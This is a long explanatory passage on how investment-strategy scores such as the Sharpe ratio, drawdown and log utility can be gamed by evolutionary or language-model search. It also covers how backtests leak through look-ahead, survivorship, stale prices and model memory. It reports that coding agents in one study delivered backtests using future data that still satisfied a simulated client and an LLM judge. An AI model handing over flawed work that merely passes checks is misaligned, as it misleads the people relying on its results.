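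## What should an investment strategy be scored on?

An investor wants high returns and low risk. The common scores are usually calculated from past prices, and they often rank different strategies first. A search can find ways to inflate every one of them.

The simplest candidate is a list of portfolio weights, the fraction of the investor's money in each asset. A search can also tune the settings of a fixed trading rule, such as the 50 in "buy when the price is above its 50-day average", or evolve the whole rule, as Allen and Karjalainen did with their trees. In *Computational Intelligence for Evolving Trading Rules*, Ghandar, Michalewicz and colleagues evolved sets of up to 30 if-then rules that rated every share in a European index. A fixed program then bought the top-rated shares and sold the bottom-rated ones. Other searches evolve formulas that predict returns, and a separate program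 does the trading.

### Choosing a few holdings

Harry Markowitz's model of 1952 describes a portfolio by two sums,

expected return = Σ wᵢμᵢ and variance = Σ wᵢwⱼσᵢⱼ,

where wᵢ is the weight of asset i, μᵢ is its expected return and σᵢⱼ is the covariance of assets i and j, which measures how far they move together. The second sum runs over all pairs, including each asset with itself. If the investor may hold any number of assets, standard software quickly finds the portfolio with the lowest variance for a given return, and an evolutionary algorithm has nothing to add.

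Most investors limit how many assets they hold. *A Scalable Algorithm for Sparse Portfolio Selection* (Bertsimas and Cory-Wright, 2018) gives two reasons: each position costs money to monitor, and clients suspect a manager with too many positions of copying an index while charging for active management. The limit adds a yes-or-no choice for every asset. An investor picking 10 stocks from 100 has about 17 trillion possible combinations.

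*A similarity measure for the cardinality constrained frontier* (Guijarro, 2018) gives an example in which a portfolio can hold at most two of four assets. The pair with the lowest variance is assets 1 and 3 for a target return of 0.4% per period, 3 and 4 for 0.25%, and 2 and 3 for 0.2%. Because a small change in the target can replace one asset with another, a method that improves a portfolio by making small adjustments to its weights can get stuck with the wrong pair.

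The four assets come from *Heuristics for cardinality constrained portfolio optimisation* (2000), an early paper that tried a genetic algorithm on the problem. Evolutionary methods suit this problem because crossover and mutation can swap whole assets, and Pareto selection can keep a range of portfolios for investors with different tastes for risk. *Large-Scale Portfolio Optimization Problem Under Cardinality Constraint With Enhanced Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms* (Ramezani and Abouei Ardakan, 2026) reports that nearly four-fifths of researchers in the field have used evolutionary algorithms and similar heuristics.

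Most of them repair illegal portfolios instead of penalising them. In one method that Ramezani and Abouei Ardakan describe, a portfolio with too many assets loses the one with the smallest weight, and a portfolio with too few gains a random asset from its parents. If the limit is three and the weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the method drops the last asset and divides the other weights by 0.9 so that they add up to 1 again. Another method chooses with equal probability between a random asset and the one with the best or worst ratio of return to risk. This steers the search towards assets that look good on their own, though an asset with a poor ratio can be valuable if it rises when the others fall.

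The difficulty of the problem is a weaker argument for evolutionary algorithms than it used to be. Bertsimas and Cory-Wright report that earlier exact methods could handle only around 400 securities, while theirs handled up to 3,200 and proved that its answers were optimal. They added a small extra term to the objective, which changes the best score by a known and usually negligible amount. *A Scalable Gradient-Based Optimization Framework for Sparse Minimum-Variance Portfolio Selection* (2025) instead uses slopes to guide its search. Its method doesn't guarantee an optimal answer in practice, but it found better portfolios than a standard exact formulation in the same computing time. The case for evolutionary algorithms is therefore stronger when the only way to score a candidate is to simulate its trades than when the score is a simple formula like Markowitz's.

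### Two strategies, four verdicts

Suppose strategy A earns 12% a year more than a risk-free deposit, with a volatility (the standard deviation of its yearly returns) of 24%. Strategy B earns 6% a year more than the deposit, with a volatility of 8%. Which is better?

| Score | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean excess return | 12% | 6% | A |
| Sharpe ratio | 0.50 | 0.75 | B |
| Mean − ½ × 2 × variance | 6.2% | 5.4% | A |
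| Mean − ½ × 4 × variance | 0.5% | 4.7% | B |

The last two rows use the same formula, mean − (λ/2) × variance, where λ is the investor's risk aversion. A's variance is 0.24² = 0.0576 and B's is 0.0064. The two strategies tie when λ is about 2.3, so setting λ to 2 selects for strategies like A, and setting it to 4 selects for strategies like B. Either value can be reasonable, but many designers choose λ without asking the investor.

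### Return

Total return is the final value of the portfolio divided by its starting value, minus 1. Excess return is total return minus what the money would have earned without risk. Both rank the riskiest strategies highest if their risks happened to pay off during the backtest.

A strategy can exploit the score by taking larger positions. If an investor borrows at the risk-free rate to double every position in strategy B, the excess return becomes 12% and the volatility 16%. Tripling the positions gives 18% and 24%, which triples the score even though the strategy is no better at choosing investments. Designers can prevent this by capping positions, scaling all candidates to the same volatility, or charging costs that rise faster than the size of a trade.

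A score that leaves out trading costs also rewards constant trading for tiny gains. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 80 trading systems built on language models and found that only 47 reported explicit transaction costs. By contrast, *Testing The Adaptive Efficiency Of U.S. Stock Markets* (Miles and Smith, 2010) used unrealistically high costs while its trading rules evolved and realistic ones for the final test, because rules that trade too often are more likely to have fitted noise.

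### The Sharpe ratio

The Sharpe ratio divides the average excess return by its standard deviation:

S = (mean return − risk-free rate) / standard deviation.

Borrowing multiplies the top and bottom of the ratio by the same amount, so the ratio doesn't change. The argument for preferring B is that an investor who borrows to triple the position gets the same volatility as A and earns 50% more. An investor who cannot borrow may still prefer A.

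Rankings by return and by Sharpe ratio also differ in real data. Ghandar and colleagues tracked a portfolio of shares that had recently returned more than their market risk would predict. From 1992 to 2005 it earned 10.8% a year above the risk-free rate, against 8.6% for the market index. But it was also more volatile than the index (25.8% against 19.0%), and its Sharpe ratio was slightly lower (0.525 against 0.531).

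Unusually good months can lower a strategy's Sharpe ratio. If a strategy earns 1%, 3%, 1% and 3% above the risk-free rate in four months, the mean is 2%, the standard deviation is 1% and the monthly Sharpe ratio is 2. If it earns 15% instead of 3% in the last month, the mean rises to 5%, but the standard deviation rises to 5.8% and the ratio falls to 0.86. The ratio falls by more than half even though no month's return is lower.

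A strategy can therefore raise its Sharpe ratio by giving up some of the gains in its best months. One way is to sell call options, which entitle the buyer to purchase a share at a fixed price. The seller collects a fee and gives up any gain above that price. Selling put options, which entitle the buyer to sell at a fixed price, brings in a similar fee, but the seller has to cover the loss if the market crashes. Between crashes, a put seller's steady returns look like skill.

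### Losses that are missing from the data

An extreme version of put selling shows how badly a backtest can mislead. A bet that each month gains 1% with probability 0.99 and loses 99% otherwise has an expected monthly return of 0.99 × 1% − 0.01 × 99% = 0. But the chance that a five-year backtest contains no loss is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%.

In those backtests the bet has a total return of 82%, a standard deviation of zero and no drawdown. If the risk-free rate is zero, its measured Sharpe ratio is infinite, while its true Sharpe ratio is zero. A single loss leaves the investor with less than 2% of the original money, even after 59 winning months.

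If the first population of a search contained 100 independent bets like this, about 55 would have perfect records, and selection would multiply them. A second test on five new years would catch only 45% of them. The score is correct for the prices in the file, but the file is too short to include a crash. Possible fixes include adding invented crashes to the backtest, banning positions that can lose nearly everything or an unlimited amount, and using a much longer history, though even 20 years would leave 9% of these bets with a clean record.

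Real option selling is usually less extreme, and it can have a positive expected return because buyers will pay extra for protection. In that case, a backtest over a calm period overstates the return, but the strategy is still profitable on average.

Return smoothing inflates the Sharpe ratio without changing the investments. Suppose a fund holds assets that rarely trade, so each month's reported return is the average of that month's true return and the previous month's. The mean stays the same, but if the true monthly returns are independent, the variance halves, which multiplies the Sharpe ratio by √2. Strategy A's ratio would rise from 0.50 to 0.71. A search that includes rarely traded assets can find this effect by itself, since stale prices make their returns look smooth. Measuring volatility over longer periods removes most of the inflation. In this example, smoothing hides 29% of the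 volatility in monthly returns but only about 2% in yearly returns.

### Maximum drawdown

Many investors worry less about volatility than about how much they could lose before a recovery. Maximum drawdown measures the worst fall from a peak:

MDD = the largest value of (Mₜ − Vₜ)/Mₜ,

where Vₜ is the portfolio's value at time t and Mₜ is its highest value up to then. If a portfolio goes from 100 to 120, then 90, then 130, its maximum drawdown is 30/120, or 25%.

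A strategy that never invests has zero drawdown, the best possible score, so designers normally combine drawdown with return. They either set a limit on drawdown or divide the yearly return by it, which gives the Calmar ratio. Both versions depend only on the single worst fall, so a strategy with ten falls of 24% beats one with a single fall of 25%. Longer records also tend to contain deeper falls, so it is unfair to compare strategies over periods of different length. The Calmar ratio, like the Sharpe ratio, also goes to infinity for the rare-loss bet in the 55% of backtests where the loss never occurs.

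Ghandar and colleagues used a graded penalty instead. They started with the return on investment and subtracted 0.01 for a small loss between one trading date and the next, 0.1 for a loss of 5% to 10%, and 10 for a larger loss. They also subtracted a penalty for each rule in the set to discourage overfitting. The loss penalty covers many losses, not just the worst, but it measures them only on trading dates, which were typically 20 days apart. A portfolio could therefore fall by 12% and recover before the next date without losing any fitness.

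### Expected utility

Economists describe attitudes to risk with a utility function, which converts wealth into a measure of how much the investor values it. A common choice is the logarithm, which gives losing everything a utility of minus infinity. A bet that is equally likely to raise or lower an investor's wealth by 50% has an expected return of zero, but the average of ln 1.5 and ln 0.5 is −0.14, so an investor with log utility would refuse it.

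Miles and Smith used log utility as the fitness function for trading rules on 24 American stocks. Each rule started with $100,000 and set the fraction to hold in the stock each day, with the rest in Treasury bills. Its score was the average of ln(final wealth) over ten trading periods of about three months each.

They chose fractions because most earlier studies had only let rules invest all the money or none of it, which lowers utility. For a stock with A's volatility of 24%, investing all the money half the time gives the same average return as investing half the money all the time, but the average variance is 0.0288 a year instead of 0.0144. If the rules had been all-or-nothing, evolution could not have found the better strategy with any fitness function. Even with fractions allowed and 50,000 rules in each generation, the evolved rules did not beat buying and holding the stocks out-of-sample.

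The main weakness of expected utility is that the designer has to choose how much the investor dislikes risk. Log utility corresponds roughly to λ = 1 in the formula for A and B, so it would pick A, which a cautious pension fund might consider reckless. Expected utility also averages over the periods in the data, so a loss that never occurred in those periods doesn't lower the score.

### A manipulation-proof measure

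In the early 2000s, four finance researchers asked whether any score could resist this kind of gaming. Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2002), in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-Proof Performance Measures*, start from the observation that anyone judged by a measure has an incentive to game it. In the version published in 2007, they show that gaming can have a substantial effect on popular measures even when trading is expensive, and they derive a measure that resists it:

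Θ = 1/((1 − ρ)Δt) × ln[(1/T) × Σ ((1 + rₜ)/(1 + fₜ))^(1 − ρ)].

Here rₜ is the strategy's return in period t, fₜ is the risk-free return, T is the number of periods, Δt is the length of a period in years and ρ is the investor's risk aversion. The formula compares each period's growth with growth at the risk-free rate, raises the result to a power that gives bad periods extra weight, takes the average and converts it back to a yearly rate. Θ is the guaranteed yearly return above the risk-free rate that the investor would accept in place of the strategy's record.

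With ρ = 3, strategy A scores about 0.034 and B about 0.050. In the four-month example, Θ correctly rises from 0.24 to 0.53 when the last month's return improves from 3% to 15%, while the Sharpe ratio falls. Selling the gains from the best months at a fair price therefore no longer raises the score.

The formula also removes an incentive to change risk partway through the year. After a lucky start, a manager judged on the Sharpe ratio can protect it by taking less risk for the rest of the year. With Θ, each period adds its own term to the sum, so past luck gives the manager no reason to change what they do next. Rácz, a researcher at Corvinus University in Budapest, explains more generally that knowing which measure the assessor uses does not help a manager score higher on it, whereas real information or skill does.

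However, Θ cannot penalise a loss that is absent from the data. In a backtest where the rare-loss bet wins every month, Θ is 0.12 for any value of ρ, well above the scores of A and B. One loss in the 60 months would lower it to about −31. The bet's average score over all possible backtests is very low, and the guarantee applies to that average. But an evolutionary search selects the best scores it finds, so it favours bets whose backtests happen to contain no losses. Θ does at least give these bets a finite score, which a better strategy could beat. It offers little protection against smoothing, which would raise A's score from about 0.034 to 0.077.

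Research on fund managers' pay suggests why selection is harder to protect from gaming than measurement. Some performance measures are immune, but *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* proves that managers with no skill can game any pay scheme that rewards superior performance, even if it postpones payments, takes bonuses back or imposes penalties. *The Hedge Fund Game* attributes this partly to managers sharing in gains more than in losses, which encourages high-variance strategies. Selection also rewards gains more than it penalizes losses, because the best candidates get many offspring, while a candidate that loses everything gets none, just like a mediocre one.

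### Scoring a forecast

When a search evolves formulas that predict returns, the designer can score the prediction without simulating any trades. The usual score is the correlation between forecasts and the returns that followed. Traders call it the information coefficient, and they often calculate it from ranks so that a few extreme days don't dominate. For n days without ties,

IC = 1 − 6 × Σ dᵢ²/(n(n² − 1)),

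where dᵢ is the difference between day i's rank by forecast and its rank by return. A high value means that the formula tends to put the days in the right order.

A forecast can do that and still lose money:

| Day | Forecast | Return | Profit from following the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2% | −2% | 2% |
| 2 | −1% | −1% | 1% |
| 3 | 1% | −20% | −20% |
| 4 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 5 | 3% | 3% | 3% |

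The ranks differ by 1, 1, 2, 0 and 0, so the information coefficient is 1 − 6 × 6/120 = 0.7. In practice, 0.1 would be impressive for short-term price forecasts. Yet a trader who bet the same amount each day on the predicted direction would have lost 12% of that amount. The coefficient doesn't measure how large the mistakes were or what the trades cost. The obvious fix is to simulate trades based on the forecast and score the profit, but that brings back all the problems of scoring profit.

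### MadEvolve

Kvasiuk, Li and colleagues (2026) faced most of these problems in *MadEvolve*, which used language models to evolve a program that trades Bitcoin. Every minute, the program uses a price forecast to choose a target position, then places one limit order (an offer to buy or sell at a stated price). The language models could rewrite only marked sections of the code, not the simulator or the accounting. The researchers fitted the forecast to prices from 2022 and 2023, scored candidate programs on 2024 and kept January to October 2025 for an out-of-sample test.

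Their fitness function was profit after fees and market impact, which is how far a trader's own orders move the price against them. They rejected the Sharpe ratio because a program can inflate it by trading only on its most confident signals and sitting out noisy periods, and they wanted one that earned money at scale. They also argue that the charge for market impact substitutes for risk aversion. This is only partly true, because the charge depends on the size and timing of trades, not on how risky the positions are. A small position with a rare but ruinous loss would incur very little charge.

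Choosing profit reopened the size loophole, which they relied on the impact charge to limit. In their model, an order moves the price in proportion to the square root of its size, so the cost rises with size to the power of 1.5, and beyond some point larger trades lose money. Taken alone, a $25,000 order costs about $1.30 in impact and a $100,000 order costs about $10.60, eight times as much for four times the size.

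That point was a long way off. If F is the original program's profit before impact and I is its impact cost, multiplying every trade by k gives a profit of

kF − k^1.5 × I.

For 2024, F was about $99,000 and I about $16,000. Ignoring any limits on order size, the best k is about 17. The impact charge would have kept a larger k from raising the score further, but a k of 17 would still have raised it nearly sevenfold, from $83,000 to about $550,000, without any improvement in the trading logic.

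Kvasiuk and colleagues therefore checked afterwards whether the evolved programs had done more than trade in larger amounts. They ran four searches for profit, each with between 743 and 1,059 candidates:

| Part evolved | Profit, 2024 | Sharpe, 2024 | Profit, 2025 test | Sharpe, 2025 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original program) | $83,000 | 4.81 | $47,000 | 3.82 |
| Target position | $533,000 | 4.83 | $271,000 | 4.45 |
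| Order placement | $2,238,000 | 6.49 | $1,205,000 | 5.12 |
| Both | $973,000 | 6.51 | $473,000 | 5.11 |
| Both, plus the forecast's inputs | $1,855,000 | 8.85 | $724,000 | 5.65 |

In the test period, the evolved programs earned 1.2 to 2.9 times as much as the original would have if scaled up to the same trading volume. Their Sharpe ratios, which scaling cannot raise, also improved, and their Calmar ratios at least doubled. But in 2024, the program with an evolved target position had almost the same Sharpe ratio as the original, so Kvasiuk and colleagues attribute most of its gain that year to its larger scale.

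The best search again depends on the score, since evolving order placement alone gave the highest test profit but evolving everything gave the highest test Sharpe ratio. The search that evolved everything kept only 39% of its 2024 profit, while the other three kept between 49% and 54%. Some decline was to be expected, because the test period was shorter and even the original program kept only 57%. Early runs had done well on 2024 and badly on 2025, so Kvasiuk and colleagues penalised programs with more than about 15 to 20 adjustable numbers to reduce overfitting.

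The best program from a simpler search with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, raised test profit from $47,000 to $340,000, mostly by trading a larger volume. Its test Sharpe ratio was 3.54, lower than the original program's 3.82. By the formula above, the original program scaled up to the same volume would have earned about $290,000.

All these profits come from a simulator that fills orders completely at the stated price and uses prices pooled from several exchanges. Kvasiuk and colleagues do not expect the same figures on a real exchange.

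In a fifth search they evolved only the inputs to the forecast and scored them on prediction:

0.4 × R² + 0.3 × IC + 0.3 × ICIR/5,

where R² is the share of the variation in returns that the forecast explains, IC is the average daily information coefficient and ICIR is that average divided by its standard deviation from day to day. R² has the largest weight, but it was so small (0.0021 at the start and 0.0043 at the end) that it supplied only 2% of the improvement in the score. About 73% came from ICIR. The weights in a sum mean little unless the designer also considers how far each part can move.

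The evolved forecast used 77 inputs instead of three and predicted better out-of-sample, with an average information coefficient of 0.099 against 0.059. When Kvasiuk and colleagues connected it to the original trading program, profit in the test period fell. They then re-tuned eight settings of the trading program on 2024 prices, once for each forecast:

| Forecast and settings | Test profit | Test Sharpe | Maximum drawdown |
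|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecast, original settings | $46,791 | 3.82 | $8,200 |
| Evolved forecast, original settings | $27,842 | 2.47 | $49,053 |
| Original forecast, re-tuned | $103,089 | 4.15 | $16,782 |
| Evolved forecast, re-tuned | $159,967 | 4.15 | $87,866 |

The original settings failed because they suited the scale of the old forecast. The new forecasts were typically about five times as large, and the program trades when a forecast exceeds a threshold based on fees. In the simplified code that Kvasiuk and colleagues published, a program with no open position needed a forecast of about 1.6 standard deviations to trade on the old scale, but only 0.3 on the new one. The information coefficient did not reflect this change because it is a rank correlation, which is the same at any scale.

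After re-tuning, the evolved forecast makes more profit than the original and matches it on the Sharpe ratio, but its drawdown is five times as large. Kvasiuk and colleagues regard the difference in profit, about $57,000, as the economically relevant comparison. An investor who could not afford to be down $88,000 along the way would choose the original forecast.

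## How can a strategy exploit the backtest that scores it?

A backtest simulates a market, and some of its simplifications and mistakes let a strategy earn simulated profits that no investor could have earned. A search that scores thousands of candidates is much more likely to trigger a given fault than a researcher who tests one strategy.

### Look-ahead

Look-ahead means using information before it was available. Suppose a share opens at 100, closes at 103 and opens the next day at 103. A rule buys every share that rises during the day. The day's rise isn't confirmed until the market closes, so the earliest the rule can buy is the next morning, at 103. If the backtest fills the order at the same day's opening price, it shows a 3% gain on this share and a profit on every other share the rule buys. The mistake is easy to make, because daily price files usually keep a day's opening and closing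 prices in the same row.

*When Alpha Disappears* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such errors by introducing them one at a time into a correct backtest. The correct version ranked large American or Chinese shares after each day's close and bought the top tenth at the next day's open. The table shows its Sharpe ratio for 2016 to 2024 and how much each error added to it. Ridge regression is a standard forecasting method, and the momentum rule ranks shares by their return over the past 20 days.

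| Backtest | Ridge, US | Ridge, China | Momentum, US | Momentum, China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct version | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Inputs that include the next three days | +19.43 | +21.70 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Orders filled at the same day's open | +21.65 | +26.16 | +5.41 | +6.29 |
| Orders filled at the same day's close | −0.03 | −0.16 | +0.03 | +0.11 |
| Inputs rescaled using the whole period | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

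Filling orders at the same day's close is also impossible, since the rule uses the closing price. But it adds almost nothing to the result, because the trade starts earning only after the price move that the rule is based on. Filling at that day's open lets the trade earn that move. This adds 5 to 6 points even for the momentum rule, although that day is only one of the 20 it uses.

Cleaning the data can also introduce look-ahead. Suppose a strategy returns 1%, 2%, 1% and −40% in four months, an average of −9%. If a filter deletes the last month as a probable data error, the average becomes 1.3%, but an investor could not have known in advance to avoid that month. *The Corporate Bond Factor Replication Crisis* (2026) finds that many published bond strategies have significant returns only with filters whose thresholds are calculated from the full sample. It cites research on share options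 in which similar filters raised Sharpe ratios from 0.5 to above 5.

### Survivorship

A backtest has survivorship bias if it includes only companies that still exist, or only those still in an index. Suppose ten shares fall from 100 to 20. Five of the companies then go bankrupt, and the other five shares recover to 30. An investor who bought all ten at 20 would have lost 25%. In a file that contains only the survivors, buying at 20 gains 50%. An evolutionary search on that file will favour rules that buy shares after a collapse, since every collapse in the file ended in a recovery.

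*Survivorship Bias in Emerging Market Small-Cap Indices* (2026) measured survivorship bias in an index of small Indian companies. A backtest returned 26.17% a year with a Sharpe ratio of 1.160 on the 252 current members, but 21.23% with a Sharpe ratio of 1.063 on all 1,437 companies that had been members during the nine-year period. Some of the 1,185 companies missing from the current list had left because they had grown too large, not because they had failed. A search that can choose which shares to buy could exploit the absence of failed companies much more heavily than this one backtest did.

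Other selection rules can cause the same problem. FinCon, a trading system built on language models, chose from companies with more than 800 news articles across its training and test periods combined. Nobody could have known at the start of the test which companies would stay in the news. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points this out in a review of 18 studies. The choice of assets was relevant in 14 of them, but none of those reconstructed which shares had been available at the time or explained how it treated companies that disappeared. Xia and colleagues report a more favourable result, that 48 of 80 systems described some control for survivorship, but those controls may be incomplete.

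### Stale prices

An index can appear predictable because some of its prices are out of date. Suppose good news in the afternoon makes every share worth 2% more, but shares making up a fifth of the index don't trade again until the next day. The index rises 1.6% that day and another 0.4% the next, when the remaining shares trade at their new prices. A rule that buys the index after a rise earns that 0.4% in a backtest, but not in a real market, where the owners of the untraded shares would not sell them at the old prices.

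Pereira (1999), in *Forecasting Ability But No Profitability*, tested whether stale prices explained the profits of two trading rules for the Australian share market. A genetic algorithm had tuned the rules on prices from 1982 to 1989. From 1990 to 1997, they beat a mix of shares and short-term bills with the same average exposure to the market. Pereira then delayed each trade by one day, by which time most stale prices should have caught up.

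| Rule | Extra return per year | After a one-day delay | Break-even cost per trade | After a one-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving average | 2.45% | 0.57% | 0.53% | 0.28% |
| Highest and lowest recent prices | 2.91% | 0.39% | 0.62% | 0.25% |

The break-even cost is the cost per trade at which the extra return disappears. With the delay, it was so low that Pereira doubted most institutions could trade profitably, especially since Australian stamp duty alone was 0.15% of each trade. But the delay also removes any real ability to forecast the next day, so the test doesn't prove that stale prices caused the whole decline.

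Both versions of the backtest used prices from after the tuning period. An ordinary out-of-sample test did not reveal the problem, because the index contained rarely traded shares in both periods.

### Orders that would not have been filled

Many backtests fill a limit order whenever the market touches its price. In practice, other orders at that price may be ahead in the queue. A buy order at 99 may go unfilled if the price touches 99 and rebounds, but it is almost certain to be filled if the price falls through 99. The trader therefore misses many of the good trades and gets nearly all the bad ones.

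Suppose that in 60% of cases the price rebounds by 1, and in the rest it falls by another 1. A backtest that fills every order shows an average profit of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 per order placed. If every order fills when the price keeps falling but only a quarter fill when it rebounds, the strategy actually loses an average of 0.25 per order placed (0.15 − 0.4 = −0.25). A search that can adjust its limit prices will move toward those where the backtest makes this error most.

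AI agents can now write entire backtests, but they often get the timing wrong. In *FinCosmos*, Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked four coding agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to find their own data and test a strategy for a simulated client. Only 63 of the 120 sessions passed a check that each trade came after its signal, and only 55 passed a check that the data stopped at the agreed date. Some sessions failed because the agent delivered nothing to check. Most of the agents' turns hit a five-minute limit, so agents with more time might do better.

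The simulated client was satisfied in 35 sessions. In 15 of these, the agent had used data from after the agreed date or filled trades before the signals that triggered them. A language model acting as judge would have accepted 17 of the 35, but programs that checked the delivered files found at least one serious fault in every one.

### Costs that the backtest leaves out

A tiny gain per trade can grow into a large paper profit if the strategy trades often enough. Suppose strategy A gains 0.04% each time it buys and sells, and does so 1,000 times a year with all its money. Strategy B gains 3% each time but trades only ten times a year. Their yearly returns depend on the cost of each purchase and sale together:

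| Cost of buying and selling | A, 1,000 trades | B, 10 trades |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 34% |
| 0.04% | 0% | 34% |
| 0.05% | −10% | 34% |
| 0.10% | −45% | 33% |

Without costs, selection favours A. It would take a cost of only about 0.01% to reverse the ranking.

Even a strategy that trades less often can lose much of its score to costs. Xu and colleagues cite an attempt to reproduce TradingAgents, a system in which several language models play different roles in a trading firm. Tested on five shares over one year, the reproduction had a Sharpe ratio of 0.43 before costs and 0.22 after them.

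A fixed percentage still leaves out market impact. Suppose a share's daily trading volume is $10 million, an order for 1% of that moves the price by 0.1%, and impact grows with the square root of the order's size, as in the model Kvasiuk and colleagues used. A signal worth 0.5% per trade before impact then earns $400 on a $100,000 order and about $1,800 on a $1 million order, but loses about $5,300 on a $4 million order. A backtest that ignores impact would report a $20,000 profit on the $4 million order. *What survives honest evaluation?* (Gencay, 2026) charges for impact in this way, along with a commission of 0.01%, a spread of 0.02% and a yearly fee of 0.5% for borrowing shares to sell.

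### Why held-out data misses the leak

Gencay also planted a leak by giving one rule each share's next-day return as an input. The rule's Sharpe ratio was 34.7 in the design period (2017 to 2021) and 51.5 in the held-out period (2022 to 2025), compared with 1.15 and 0.60 for buying and holding all the shares. The rule also passed a statistical correction for the number of strategies tried, with the highest possible value of 1.00.

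Held-out data can't expose this leak, because the same code supplies tomorrow's return in both the training and held-out periods. Correcting for the number of trials doesn't catch it either, because that correction only accounts for luck, and this score is high because of the leak.

Gencay intended the test as an extreme counterexample and suggests treating any two-digit Sharpe ratio as a sign of leaked information. Smaller leaks are harder to spot. Suppose a rule bets each day on whether a share will rise or fall by 1%, and guesses at random except on one day in ten, when it has the answer from leaked data. It is right 55% of the time, which gives a yearly Sharpe ratio of about 1.6 and would look like a good but believable strategy in both periods.

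A more direct test is to alter every price after a given day, run the strategy again and check whether any of its decisions up to that day change. If any do, future information has leaked into them. When Zhang and colleagues did this with prices from 2024, the forecasts from their correct backtest stayed the same, while forecasts that used data from the next three days changed.

Gencay makes it impossible for a proposed strategy to use look-ahead, meaning data from the future. The language model that proposes strategies can't write its own code. It chooses from a list of approved inputs and operations, and the system rejects anything else. The list leaves out tomorrow's return, delays can only point backwards in time, and the trading engine acts on each signal one day later. Telling a model to avoid look-ahead is much weaker, because the model can still use the future data.

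The approved list protects only against the leaks its designer thought of. Gencay's own share data comes from a current list of companies and includes only eight that stopped trading during the period, so it has some survivorship bias. Gencay acknowledges that this makes the trading strategies' results look better. The list also can't control how information already in the language model affects which approved inputs it selects.

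### When the language model remembers the test period

If a language model was trained on text up to 2024, that text probably included reports that the chipmaker Nvidia's shares soared in 2023. A strategy the model proposes for a backtest covering that year may favour chipmakers for that reason. The leak is in the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The strategy itself need not contain any future prices, so changing the future data would not reveal the leak.

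The largest measured effects come from systems in which a language model makes the trading decisions itself. *Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested five such systems, all running on GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023. It compared their performance in six months of 2021 and six months of 2024, when market returns were nearly the same (13.79% and 13.35%). In the later period, the systems' Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower and their returns 50% to 72% lower. In a separate test, GPT-4o and two other models averaged more than 85% on questions about past prices and market events.

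That comparison can't show how much of the decline came from memory, because training also gives a model more legitimate information about the years it covers, and six months is a very short time over which to measure a Sharpe ratio. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) demonstrates the first problem using forecasts of yes-or-no events. Zhang and Stadie gave five leading models only questions that were settled after their training data ended, so none could have memorised the answers. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions, a gap that would have counted as leakage under the usual check.

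Zhang and Stadie propose two better comparisons. The first looks for a sudden drop in accuracy at the training cutoff, which suggests leakage because memory of outcomes stops there, while legitimate knowledge should fade gradually. The second uses another model with an earlier cutoff to show how performance would have changed without leakage. Zhang and Stadie found one sign of leakage at a cutoff, but no significant sign in five models that had scored better before their cutoffs than after.

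Even a vague memory of the outcome can distort the score a lot. Suppose an honest forecast gives an event a 60% chance and the event happens, so the squared error is 0.4² = 0.16. If a faint memory moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 80%, the error falls to 0.04. That reduction is three-quarters of what a perfect memory would give.

Training separate models on earlier and later text gives a cleaner measurement of leakage, because both can be tested on the same dates. In *DatedGPT* (2026), access to later text raised one model's average return from 0.283% to 0.330% and its Sharpe ratio from 3.20 to 3.65. The effect varied by model. Among the others compared, one model's Sharpe ratio rose only from 3.37 to 3.52, another's rose from 0.86 to 1.46, and a third model showed no consistent gain.

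Another approach tries to subtract the memory. Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, run the model twice for each word of its answer. One run sees the financial data, while the other sees only the company, the date and a prompt designed to bring out what the model remembers. The adjusted score for each possible word is

(1 + α) × score with data − α × score from memory,

where α is larger when the model seems unusually sure of what happened on that date. Suppose "buy" scores 2 and "sell" 1.5 with the data, but 3 and 1 from memory. With α = 0.5, "buy" gets 1.5 and "sell" gets 1.75, so the decision changes. On prices from 2010 to 2020, this cut one model's average return by 67.1%, the largest reduction among five small models. The three larger ones performed about the same as before on prices from 2025, which suggests that the method mostly removed memory and left their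 reasoning intact.

Testing only on dates after the model's training cutoff is a simpler way to avoid the problem, provided the developer has stated the cutoff correctly. But it leaves little data, and each new model moves the cutoff forward. Gencay calculates that a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 needs about eleven years of results to be clearly distinguishable from luck. In the review by Xu and colleagues, 11 of the 16 papers to which the issue applied disclosed nothing about what the model might remember.

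Xia and colleagues describe "blindfolded" tests, which keep the older data but hide the dates and the names of the assets. Xu and colleagues warn that the remaining details may still identify the episode. For example, a stock index that falls by a third in five weeks and recovers within five months is easy to recognise as the crash of 2020. Hiding names also removes information that a real investor would have had. Telling the model to ignore later events is no substitute, because models can't reliably judge which period their knowledge comes from (*All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, 2026).

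*Profit Mirage* recommends having the model write a fixed trading rule instead of making each trading decision. This gives the model less opportunity to use what it remembers about the backtest period, and anyone can inspect the rule for company names and dates. However, the model may still choose a type of rule because it has read that such rules did well in those years, and inspecting the code would not reveal that.

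## Why does a longer search make the winning score less trustworthy?

The more candidates a search scores, the more likely it is to find one whose score is too high. Part of the excess is due to luck, and this part grows slowly with the number of candidates and can be estimated. The rest comes from candidates that exploit loopholes or evaluator faults. A long search will probably find a rare exploit that a short one would probably miss, and correcting the score for luck doesn't remove the exploit's effect.

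### Selecting for luck

Each score can be treated as the sum of merit and error. For a trading strategy, merit is the Sharpe ratio it would show over an endless record, and error is its luck in the years tested. Even if the errors average zero across all candidates, the winner's error tends to be positive. It won because its sum was high, so it probably had above-average luck as well as above-average merit.

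If merit and error are independent and normally distributed, a candidate that scores s above the average has an expected merit above the average of

s × σₘ²/(σₘ² + σₑ²),

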